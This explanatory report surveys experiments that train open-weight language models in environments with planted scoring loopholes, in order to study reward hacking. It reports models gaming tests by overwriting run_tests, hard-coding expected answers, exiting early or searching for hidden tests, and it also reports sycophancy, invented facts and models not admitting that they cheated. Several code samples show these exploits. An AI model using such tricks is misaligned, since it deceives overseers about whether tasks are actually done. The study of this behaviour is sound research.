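# Training Open-Weight Language Models in Hackable and Sound Environments: Controlled Reinforcement-Learning Experiments on Reward Hacking

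## How reinforcement learning can reward the wrong answer

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system collects reward through a flaw in the scoring of its work instead of doing the task. The concern is older than today's language models, but it has become a practical one for them because developers now train models on large collections of automatically marked tasks, and some of the marking programs give full marks to wrong work. Since late 2025, several groups have studied the problem by experiment. They take an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that outsiders can train it further. They train one copy in a setting with a known scoring flaw and another in the same setting with the flaw repaired, then compare how much the two copies cheat.

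### From a task to an update

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A language model's output is partly random, so the same task can produce many different attempts, called rollouts. A scoring rule gives each rollout a number, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns only from these rollouts and their rewards, without being shown a correct solution.

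Earlier methods took the reward from a reward model, a separate neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, replaced the reward model with a verification function on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The model being trained gets a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier is whatever determines the reward. On a mathematics problem it may compare the final answer with a stored one, on a programming task it usually runs a set of tests, and in some set-ups it is another language model. The tasks and the verifier together make up an environment.

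The usual training rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The training program samples a group of rollouts on the same task and scores each one against the rest of its group. The resulting number is the rollout's advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage, so the rule doesn't single out the line of a program that earned the reward.

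Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task and two of them pass the tests. Each passing program gets a reward of 1 and each failing one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The passing programs are 0.75 above the mean and the failing ones are 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. A program's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is about +1.73 for each passing program and −0.58 for each failing one.

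The two programs that passed each get +1.73, even if one solves the problem and the other passes only because of a gap in the tests.

If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software has to guard against dividing by it.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the update exactly for pass-or-fail rewards. If k of G rollouts pass, the update on that task points from the average failing rollout towards the average passing one and is scaled by the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G. This factor is zero when all the rollouts pass or all fail, and reaches its maximum, 0.5, when half pass.

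Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick give the probability of one as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the task and G is the group size. For a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, this is about two thirds. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a popular variant of GRPO that discards these groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones.

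A cheat that never appears in the rollouts earns no reward, so a flaw in the scoring can remain in an environment for a whole training run without affecting the model. Once the cheat appears in a group where other rollouts fail, the formula treats it as a success and reinforces it by an amount that depends on how rare successes are in that group.

### When the verifier accepts a wrong answer

A verifier checks something narrower than what its designer wants. For example, a task might ask for a function that decides whether a word reads the same backwards, and the verifier might test that it returns true for "level" and "noon" and false for "apple". The following program passes all three tests.

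```python
def is_palindrome(word):
    return word in ("level", "noon")
```

It gives the wrong answer for "radar" and almost every other palindrome, but it gets a reward of 1, the same as an honest solution.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, calls a case where the verifier accepts a wrong answer a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. This rate is meaningful only alongside a description of the wrong answers, since a verifier can reject nearly all careless mistakes and still accept every faulty program of one particular kind. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers with short, ordinary bugs. One took the first number anywhere in a response as the final answer to a mathematics problem, and another accepted any program that printed the expected text. On wrong answers that Ray generated to probe these bugs, the faulty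 mathematics verifier accepted 83% and the faulty code verifier 56%, while stricter versions accepted none. A blind search through a fixed pool of answer templates, guided only by the reward, found a wrong answer that the faulty mathematics verifier accepted within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. The pool already contained many such answers, so the result indicates how quickly feedback can pick out an available exploit, but not how often a language model would write one unprompted.

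A loophole is a flaw that makes an environment reward some answers that do not do the task, and an exploit is a behaviour that uses it. A hackable environment has a loophole, and the matched sound environment has the same tasks with the loophole closed. Reward hacking, or hacking for short, is getting reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines the term by an outcome over training, in which the reward that the model trains on rises while the true objective falls. Researchers can apply the first, narrower definition to a single rollout if they know whether that rollout did the task. They usually do not know this, as the same paper points out, and have to infer hacking from later tests, which is one reason to plant a loophole on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) requires that the designer define the possible hacks in advance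 and that a program can detect each one with certainty.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies false positives that read as honest attempts but contain a real mistake that the tests happen to miss. GRPO cannot distinguish these from programs that list the expected answers. Both kinds of false positive differ from random marking errors because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time the model writes it.

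Loopholes are easy to find in the environments that people actually use. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. For 11 of the tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. One such patch, for the web framework Django, set the required security variables only for the literal file names in the test. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as attacker, the share rose to 57.8%, and Rajan concludes that such figures depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. The count is also generous, because it includes patches that went wrong only on inputs the bug report did not mention. The stronger attacker's patch failed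 on an input mentioned in the bug report for only 21.8% of tasks.

Those patches came from a model instructed to cheat. Rajan also examined the training data for an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, whose developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests. Of the 873 attempts that Rajan ran alongside the real fix, a reviewing model classified 6.9% as wrong despite passing the tests. One of them checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. No person labelled these cases, and a second model's review would put the share as high as 10.5%.

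Developers also find such faults during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments before they started, yet still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single run. Some of the fixes were for broken tasks rather than loopholes, but several public environments revealed the answer. SWE-Gym, a set of software repair tasks, left the original developers' fix in the project's version history, where a model could look it up.

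### Why the experiments use open-weight models

Finished commercial models cheat. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, gives rates of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

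Such a gap does not measure how hackable each company's training environments were, because the models also differ in size, the text they first learned from, their reinforcement-learning tasks and whatever their developers did afterwards to suppress cheating. Outsiders can see very little of this.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard programming problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, first in the project's version history, then in the version-control system's underlying storage, and finally across the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. This is plausible, and the leak in SWE-Gym is the kind that could teach it. But a programmer stuck on a bug would also search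 the history, so the models could have learned the habit from human text, or they could have worked it out on the spot. Records of what a finished model does cannot show which explanation is correct.

To isolate a loophole's effect, researchers have to train the model twice from the same parameters, with the same tasks, settings and amount of training, so that only the loophole differs. Zhang did this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, training both with GRPO on the same 250 short Python exercises for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded using the exercises' original tests, about three per task, and the other using a larger set of about a hundred per task. Zhang repeated the pair of runs with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. On most tasks the two test sets have no tests in common, so the runs differ in which tests they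 use as well as how many. Any difference between the two copies must still come from the tests.

Each environment needs several training runs because whether a model finds an exploit early, late or never depends on random sampling. If there is only one run of each, and the model cheats in the hackable environment but not in the sound one, the difference could be luck.

The sound run also helps separate the effects of learning to hack from other effects of training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) tested whether learning to hack makes a model misbehave more broadly, as researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2025 for one of the company's own models. Golechha and colleagues had neither the weights of Anthropic's model, Claude, nor the details of its training, so they rebuilt the experiment on open models. Among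 them was Olmo 3, whose developers have published the whole training process along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at each stage. For one of their Olmo models, the comparison run, with the hacks disabled, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. Without that run, they could have mistakenly attributed all of the change during training to the loophole. They have published their own checkpoints too, so others can examine the trained models directly.

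People outside the large companies can do work of this kind. Manifund's *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, the funding page for a set of such experiments by Aria Wong, lists a total cost of $7,909, mostly for rented processors. An outside user commented there that the code replicates.

A matched pair of runs can show whether the loophole causes the hacking or whether the model would have cheated as much after the same training in a sound environment. Most of the other open questions concern the course of a hackable run. Training can reward an exploit only after the model produces one, and it is not obvious where the first exploit comes from or why some models never produce one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which describes work with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reports that Qwen models learned to hack only very slowly unless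 the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Other questions are how fast hacking spreads once it starts, how much warning developers get, and, since most tasks in a real training set are presumably sound, how small a share of hackable tasks is enough to produce it. It is also unclear whether these findings hold for larger models. Zhang's models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and the largest that Golechha and colleagues trained has about 120 billion, while the models people worry about most are ones that only a few companies can train, in far more varied environments.

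## How a loophole is planted and how hacking is counted

Researchers who plant a loophole need two scores for every answer: the reward, which a cheating answer can obtain, and a measure of true success that the loophole cannot affect. Most hack rates come from comparing the two scores, and others come from looking for the exploit directly in the answer. Experiments differ in what the model sees, how much reward a cheating answer receives, and how exactly they measure true success.

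### The main designs

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding environment in which the model can replace the tests. The tasks are medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each prompt gives the problem, some examples and a note that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The model never sees that function, which contains the real tests. If its answer defines another function with the same name, the new function replaces the original and the real tests do not run. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing whatever `run_tests` now contains, so a wrong program with an empty `run_tests` gets 3.5, the same as a correct one. The researchers measure true success by running the original tests separately.

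*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model rewrite the problem as well as the test. The task is to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each given number once. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another file with the checking function. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, an honest solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model can cheat by changing the target to 15 and writing 3 + 5 + 7, or by making the checking function always return true. It gets the main part of its reward if the test file returns true. True success depends on the original numbers and target, so it can be measured exactly and with little compute.

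In other environments the model cannot touch the tests but can see some of them. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, asked for code that passes the examples in the prompt, and gave full reward to any program that did. One of their problems asks for the nth digit of the sequence 123456789101112..., with the examples that n = 3 gives 3 and n = 11 gives 0. This program would earn full reward:

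```python
class Solution:
    def findNthDigit(self, n):
        return 0 if n == 11 else 3
```

A larger set of hidden tests measures true success. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses a similar split to evaluate finished agents. It holds back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent works in a directory that contains the problem, a solution file, a file of the remaining test cases and a script that runs them. It can cheat by copying the expected answers into its code, writing a program that reads them from the test file, or editing the script.

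Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, took 103 programming problems and changed the expected answers in the tests to wrong ones. A program can pass by recognising the test inputs and returning those wrong answers, or by calling `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the run with a success code before any test executes. The system prompt describes both tricks, with an example of each. Because a correct program cannot pass, every pass counts as a hack.

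Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for reinforcement learning, removed the need for tests. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model writes short texts under stated constraints, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and the word "energy" at least twice. The share of constraints that the text meets is usually its visible score. There is also a hidden score, which is 1 if the text contains an arbitrary word such as "silver" and 0 otherwise. The prompt does not mention the word. The reward is

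reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

where w is the weight on the hidden score. Suppose w is 0.3. A text that meets six of nine constraints without "silver" gets 0.7 × 6/9, or about 0.47. One that meets only five but contains "silver" gets 0.7 × 5/9 + 0.3, or about 0.69.

Each of these environments has one or a few loopholes. EleutherAI's *Djinn* library contains the group's 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own insecure verifier, and a secure verifier scores the same answers. The software checks that a reference solution passes both verifiers, that a sample exploit passes only the insecure one, and that the insecure verifier rejects exploits of other types. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. A much harder one is to alter the inputs from which the verifier computes the right answers. EleutherAI put hints in the problem descriptions, disguised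 as specifications, logs or error messages, so that a model could in principle work out the exploit.

Loopholes can also be planted outside programming. In a medical environment that Wong and colleagues built, the patient's question suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. A reply earns a reward of 1 for agreeing with a real physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing only with the patient, so cheating earns half as much as success. In their coding environment, cheating earns as much as success, and in Jose and Stastny's environment, honest work earns nothing for correctness. These differences in reward alone could make the same model hack at different rates.

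### What the control has to keep the same

The control should have the same starting weights, tasks, training settings, problem order, prompts and set of random seeds as the hackable environment. Honest answers should earn the same reward in both. Wong and colleagues ran every condition ten times, using a different seed each time to set the order of the problems.

It is hard to keep the prompt the same in both environments. Wong and colleagues treat the words that name `run_tests` as part of the loophole, and at least in their early runs, the control had neither those words nor the flaw, so comparing the two environments shows only the combined effect of the wording and the flaw. A stricter control would keep the wording and run the real tests where the model's code cannot replace them. A model that wrote its own `run_tests` merely because the prompt mentioned one would then do so in both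 environments, but only the hackable one would reward it for skipping the tests.

Altered tests pose a different problem. If researchers block the exploits but leave the wrong answers, no program can pass and the model has almost nothing to learn from. If they also correct the answers, honest solutions earn reward, so the control differs from the hackable environment in more than its loophole. The keyword design has the simplest control because researchers only need to set w to zero.

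The control may also have loopholes. *Avalon-M1* reports that closing one loophole often led the model to exploit another. In one variant, the test runner read the reward from a file that the model could write to. If the control has an undiscovered loophole, the comparison will understate the effect of the planted one. Researchers therefore need to inspect the control's high-scoring answers too.

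Even a well-matched control does not receive the same updates as the model trained with the loophole. When the loophole is closed, more groups of rollouts on hard problems fail entirely, and the model learns nothing from them. The two models can therefore learn different amounts in the same number of training steps. Researchers cannot remove this difference by matching settings, because it is partly a consequence of the loophole, but it matters when they compare how much the models changed in other respects.

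After training, both models should face the same test. Wong and colleagues measure hacking with the loophole open and coding ability with it closed. In the hacking test, they replace the name `run_tests` with one of eleven others, such as `verify_answer`, so that memorising the original name doesn't help a model hack.

### One program under different rules

Suppose a task gives a list of at least two numbers and asks for the largest gap between neighbours after sorting. A model might answer as follows.

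```python
class Solution:
    def largestGap(self, nums):
        nums = sorted(nums)
        return max(b - a for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]))

def run_tests():
    print(Solution().largestGap([3, 9, 4]))
```

The method is correct and the program would have passed the real tests, but it replaces them with a function that prints a number and checks nothing.

Wong and colleagues do not count this program as reward hacking. They require a hack to pass the model's own `run_tests` and fail the real tests, so they put the program in a separate category, "Correct; Attempted Reward Hacking". Deng and colleagues use the same loophole and prompt wording, but they count the program as a hack because they count any answer with a harmful `run_tests`. They consider a `run_tests` harmful if it accepts a placeholder solution that always returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than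 the real tests. A function that only prints meets this definition because it accepts the placeholder.

A third approach is to disregard the override and compare scores. Khalifa and colleagues count a hack when the reward test passes and the true check fails. EleutherAI subtracts the secure verifier's score from the insecure verifier's and calls the difference the reward gap. The program above passes both checks, so its gap is zero. The table applies the three rules to this program and three variations.

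| Answer | Successful override | Harmful override | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method; `run_tests` only prints | Not a hack | Hack | 0 |
| Wrong method; `run_tests` only prints | Hack | Hack | 1 |
| Wrong method; `run_tests` makes one valid check, which the method fails | Not a hack (attempted) | Hack | 0 |
| Wrong method; no override, but weak training tests accept it | Not a hack | Not a hack | 1 |

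A careful programmer might write the answer with one valid check, but it is a hack under a literal reading of Deng and colleagues' rule, because one check is strictly weaker than a full set of tests.

The best counting rule depends on the question. Successful hacks show how much reward the model gets without solving the task, while overrides show the habit that training is building. That habit can spread through correct answers too, because GRPO gives the same credit to every token in a rewarded program. The choice of rule can change the reported hacking rate considerably. In early runs of the overwriting experiment, about 79% of the trained model's answers were successful hacks, and another 14% were correct answers with an override.

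### Where the counts go wrong

The reward gap is the rule most vulnerable to weak tests. If the insecure verifier has too few tests, it passes honest programs that contain a bug. The secure verifier fails them, so they are counted as hacks. EleutherAI found that such programs made up many of the apparent hacks in one of its training runs, and reduced the problem in newer versions of the dataset. Its software can also send suspicious answers to another language model to check whether they exploit a bug other than the intended one.

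If the supposedly secure tests miss a wrong answer, a program that overrides the training tests will look correct and the hack will go uncounted. Tests that are too strict can have the opposite effect. Wong and colleagues require a correct program to finish within time and memory limits, so one that uses a right but slow method and also overrides `run_tests` could be counted as a successful hack.

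Deng and colleagues try to separate hard-coding from honest mistakes in their visible-examples environment with a strict rule: an answer is a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and none of the hidden tests. This rule can miss clear hacks, such as the digit program above. That program returns 3 for everything except n = 11, and the 17th digit of the sequence is also 3. If n = 17 is among the hidden tests, the program passes one of them and is classified as "other". If each hidden test has a one-in-ten chance of a lucky match, about 96% of such programs would not be counted as hacks on a problem with thirty hidden tests. The rule can also count an honest mistake as a hack. One program that Deng and colleagues print as an example of shortcut behaviour reverses a list of strings and joins them. It contains no memorised answers and might just be a bad attempt at the problem.

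A language model can instead act as a judge by reading the program. Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests, judges and a detector for edited test files with human review. The judges worked well on unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little. But Wong and colleagues found that their judge missed hacks slightly more often when the code had many comments or printed "All tests passed!". When they used the judge to penalise hacking during training, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. A judge used in training is therefore a poor choice for the final count.

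Some apparent cheating may be a response to confusing instructions. In their visible-examples prompt, Deng and colleagues ask for "the most minimalist" code and say that it should pass the examples shown, but also that correctness matters. A model that hard-codes the examples could be following part of that request. Altered tests create a sharper conflict, because the model has to choose between the written problem and tests that contradict it.

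Researchers can check for confusion by measuring the behaviour before training and by rewording the prompt. In the early version of the overwriting experiment, the untrained model hacked or tried to in only 0.09% of answers. The researchers also tried two other prompts, one explaining that `run_tests` raises an error when a test fails and one stating that writing a function with that name would replace the real one. The model learned to hack with both, although only about 21% of its answers were hacks with the first, and each prompt had a single run. These results make simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for the main result, but they do not establish what the model understood, because training will reinforce a rewarded override whatever led the model to write it.

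Searching for telltale words takes less compute than using a judge, but it is less reliable. A search for `run_tests` cannot distinguish an empty function from a fair check. Searching the model's written reasoning for words such as "hack" is also unreliable when the prompt contains those words. Jose and Stastny's prompt describes "reward hacks" and asks the model to reason before it writes code, so a model could repeat the phrase while deciding to solve the problem honestly. A model could also hard-code the answers without using the word. Wong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by training without written reasoning and classifying programs by what they do.

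### Rates that cannot be compared

Wong and colleagues' hack rates cannot be set beside Deng and colleagues' rates for the same loophole, even though both groups trained Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode problems. A reader would first have to add the correct answers with harmful overrides to the former, along with the failed attempts. The two groups also differ on when hacking has taken over. Deng and colleagues wait until at least half of all rollouts are hacks. Wong and colleagues say that a run is hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, so if a fifth of the answers are correct, just over a fifth need to be hacks. (They also include runs in which correct answers fall below half their original rate.)

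Rates of hard-coding are also hard to compare. Deng and colleagues count an answer as hard-coded only if it fails every hidden test. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on ordinary programming problems, they instead asked a judge model to look for copied values and fixed answers. Their figures for those problems therefore do not measure the same thing as their exact figures for the arithmetic game.

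The measured hacking rate also depends on the unit of counting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which plants hacks in text games, counts a whole series of games as hacked if the model uses any planted hack in any of them, even if it only reads a hidden solution file. If a model had an independent 5% chance of hacking in each game, 14% of three-game series and 40% of ten-game series would count as hacked.

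A baseline matters even more for a keyword rate than for the other measures, because a model can use the word without having learned that it is rewarded. Prime Intellect found "whisper" in about 84% of the model's stories about an ancient forest before any training. A text can also contain the word and meet every stated constraint, in which case the model receives the hidden reward and still does the task.

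Jose and Stastny's rates depend on a prompt that explains the exploits and on tests that no correct program can pass, so they cannot show how often a model would find a loophole unaided, or choose it when honest work would earn the same reward. The safest comparison is between a hackable run and its control in the same study, with hacking counted by the same rule in both.

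## The same model trained with and without the loophole

Wong and colleagues first described their test-overwriting experiment in *Steering RL Training* (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems, three times with the loophole open and three times with it closed, using a different random seed each time. Each run lasted 200 GRPO steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, 256 in all. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so a run took about three hours on four H200 processors.

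Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the loophole, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. The researchers then tested the finished models on separate problems, with the loophole open and the test function renamed. Models trained with the loophole hacked in about 79% of their answers, compared with about 0% for models trained without it. Another 14% of the loophole-trained models' answers were correct but still replaced the tests, bringing the total that replaced them to about 93%.

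The untrained model and the control, which had not been rewarded for hacking, saw the same prompts in that test and almost never hacked. This shows that neither mentioning `run_tests` nor ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems is enough to produce the behaviour.

During training, hacks and correct answers with an override both rose. Towards the end of some runs, correct programs with an override declined and wrong ones increased. Once almost every rollout contains a working override, correct and wrong programs both earn a reward of 3.5, so training no longer favours correct ones.

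Some overrides returned immediately without checking anything, some contained incorrect test cases that matched the model's own incorrect solution, and others looked like real tests. The example below shows one of these forms, using the largest-gap problem from the previous section.

```python
def run_tests():
    def check_equal(got, expected):
        if got != expected:
            print("Mismatch")
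    check_equal(Solution().largestGap([3, 9, 4]), 5)
```

The test function compares the program's answer with the right one, but if they differ, it only prints a message. The environment counts a program as failing only if the function raises an error, so any program that runs passes.

### Whether the model misunderstood the prompt

The model may be writing `run_tests` innocently, as a placeholder for real tests that someone else will supply, and some of its comments fit this explanation. Wong and colleagues later had a language model label hacks from around the time when hacking took over. About 37% of these hacks included a remark about the test function, such as that it was optional or only a skeleton, and about 42% included a comment describing the code as broken, unfinished or inefficient. But comments are weak evidence of how the model arrived at its code, and the researchers treat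 many of these remarks as unfaithful.

The two reworded prompts test the explanation more directly. The model learned to hack even when one prompt stated that the model's own `run_tests` would replace the real one. With the other prompt, the hacking rate in the final test was lower, about 21%, but this result is hard to interpret. The researchers report that hacking spread to nearly all training responses with every prompt they tried, and with one run per prompt, they could not tell whether the wording or chance produced the lower rate.

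The researchers also tried two set-ups in which the prompt contained a test function with ten of the real tests and asked the model to return it with the solution. The model learned to hack in both, but the untrained model and the control also showed some hacking. The model also sometimes left out the function, which could have been careless or deliberate. The researchers chose the overwriting loophole for the main experiment partly because the untrained model rarely used it, which makes any later hacking easy to attribute to training.

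### Flattery and invented facts

The group's medical environment, introduced in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), gives half reward for sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The questions come from a medical website, and a judge model compares each reply with a physician's. One question, about which everyday habits damage teeth, includes the false suggestion that smoking strengthens the gums and protects against cavities.

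The untrained model already agreed with some of the wrong suggestions, so the models trained with and without the loophole differ in how often they agree. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times for 400 steps. Their two best countermeasures lowered sycophancy by 22.4 and 23.2 percentage points, back to the control's level, so the loophole's effect is roughly that large. The trained models also used phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, although the reward did not depend on them.

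The model learned to agree with the patient even though this earned half the reward of a correct answer, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards when it computes advantages. If none of 16 replies to a hard question is correct and one agrees with the patient, that reply's reward is 0.5, the group mean is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.121, so its advantage is about +3.9. A single correct reply among 15 failures would have a reward of 1, a mean of 0.063 and a standard deviation of 0.242, which also gives +3.9. The division therefore cancels the difference in reward whenever the group contains no correct reply. The untrained model answered the training questions correctly only about a quarter of the time, so such groups were probably common.

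In a third environment, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward adds three scores between 0 and 1: the share of factual claims that a Wikipedia extract supports, the number of claims divided by 15 (capped at 1), and a judge's rating of quality. A further term penalises very simple prose. The hackable version counts the number of claims twice. Both versions use the same prompts, so this comparison avoids the difference in wording that complicates the coding experiment.

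After 200 steps, control models made the equivalent of five or six claims per biography, and the extract supported about half of them. Models trained with the doubled weight made about 14, and the extract supported 11% of them. (Some of the unsupported claims may still be true, because the extract covers only the beginning of the article.) These models had learned to fill their sentences with dates, institutions and awards.

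But the control was not entirely sound. Under its equal weights, the three average scores add up to 1.46 for the fact-inventing models and 1.40 for the control models. The control would therefore have rewarded inventing facts slightly more than the style its own models learned. In this case, the doubled weight changed which behaviour the models learned, even though inventing facts was possible and well rewarded in both environments.

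### Write access to the tests in other models

Qwen3-4B had already been trained with reinforcement learning before Wong and colleagues used it, so it could have learned a tendency to hack then. To reduce this risk, Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, chose two models from late 2024: Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They consider these among the last models released before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became standard.

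The environment closely resembles the one in the overwriting experiment. It uses LeetCode problems, the same rewards and 200 steps of 256 rollouts. The model can rewrite `run_tests` in the hackable version but not in the control. Wu and Tang measured hacking in both groups with write access enabled, and problem-solving with it disabled. They also trained two Qwen3 models with the loophole but reported no control for them.

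| Model | Hack rate, trained with write access | Hack rate, trained without | Problems solved, trained with write access | Problems solved, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | not reported | 11.5% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | not reported | 14.0% | not reported |

The Qwen3-4B figure nearly matches the 79% in the original experiment, but the settings are so similar that it is closer to a repetition of that experiment than to a test under new conditions. The results for Phi and Llama are more informative because they show the same contrast in models from other developers. They also show how much less the models learned with the loophole. Phi solved 15.2% of the problems after training in the control and only 1.2% after training with write access.

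Training went differently than in Wong and colleagues' runs, where Qwen3-4B almost never replaced the tests at first. Phi and Llama did so in a large share of rollouts from the first step. Wu and Tang describe the prompt as the problem and a function signature, but the models used the exact name `run_tests` by step 5, so the prompt probably mentioned it. Most of these early overrides earned nothing extra, because the models wrote real checks that their own programs failed. At step 5, for instance, Phi wrote a check that wrongly asserted that "abc" and "abdc" are not one edit apart, so even a correct program would have failed it. Phi's program received only the 0.5 for compiling.

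Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems, but they seldom succeeded. From about step 25 they began to replace the tests again, this time with functions that only printed a message such as "All tests passed", which earned full reward. Wu and Tang call this return to hacking the rebound and observed it with five random seeds for each model.

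They argue that the rebound occurs because honest reward is scarce. To test this, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower, which is good evidence that honest success delays the rebound. They also suggest that the models learned what kind of output would pass from their earlier honest attempts, but the experiments do not test that. A simpler explanation is that a few rollouts happened to contain a test function that checked nothing, and the reward made such functions more common.

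### Leaked answers and faulty answer checkers

Overwriting tests is an unusual exploit because it leaves obvious evidence in the program. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, wanted exploits that a reader might miss. They built a detector called TRACE, which cuts the model's written reasoning short and measures how early the model can give a rewarded answer. To get pairs of hacking and non-hacking models for testing TRACE, they trained Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with and without loopholes.

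They trained with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others on the same task but does not divide by the standard deviation. For mathematics, they used two loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In the other, the verifier accepted any negative number as correct. For programming, either the prompt contained a solution, along with an instruction not to cheat, or the verifier accepted any program containing the keyword `else`.

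The models learned to use these loopholes, often without any sign of it in their reasoning. One model worked through a problem about counting the arrangements of seven books, got 115,200, and answered −115,200. The verifier accepted this answer, although the correct one is 48 and a number of arrangements cannot be negative. In the leaked-answer environment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to copy the ID number and failed when the researchers replaced that number with a wrong one.

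These pairs cannot show how often a loophole leads to hacking, because the training procedure was designed to end in hacking. Wang and colleagues called a model a hacking model only if it earned more reward in its hackable environment than its counterpart earned in the clean one, and they continued training until it did. The two models in a pair may therefore have had different amounts of training. The `else` loophole also makes the count of hacks less reliable, because many honest programs use that keyword, and an honest program with a bug would earn the reward and count as a hack.

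One of their side experiments is more informative about the loophole itself. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the leaked answer either directly or as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. With the direct answer, reward nearly reached its maximum within a few steps. Calculations with one, two or three stages made the exploit harder to use and delayed the hacking for progressively longer, but reward still eventually approached 1 in every case.

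### A prompt that permits shortcuts

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting in which the model does not have to discover the loophole. Qwen3-8B has up to three turns to solve each programming problem. The tests are read-only, but the prompt tells the model to make them pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and says that printing the expected outputs counts as success. After a failed turn, the model also sees the input and expected output of the first test it failed.

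Of the attempts collected before reinforcement learning, about 41% passed the visible tests and 24% were honest passes, so roughly 40% of the passing solutions were cheats. The researchers then trained the model with plain GRPO for 120 steps, using 12 seeds, and evaluated it on 60 other problems. After training, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats, depending on the settings, and only 5% to 8% of all attempts were honest passes. For the larger Qwen3-14B, 95.9% of passing solutions were cheats. The increase in cheating is approximate because the problems before and after training differed.

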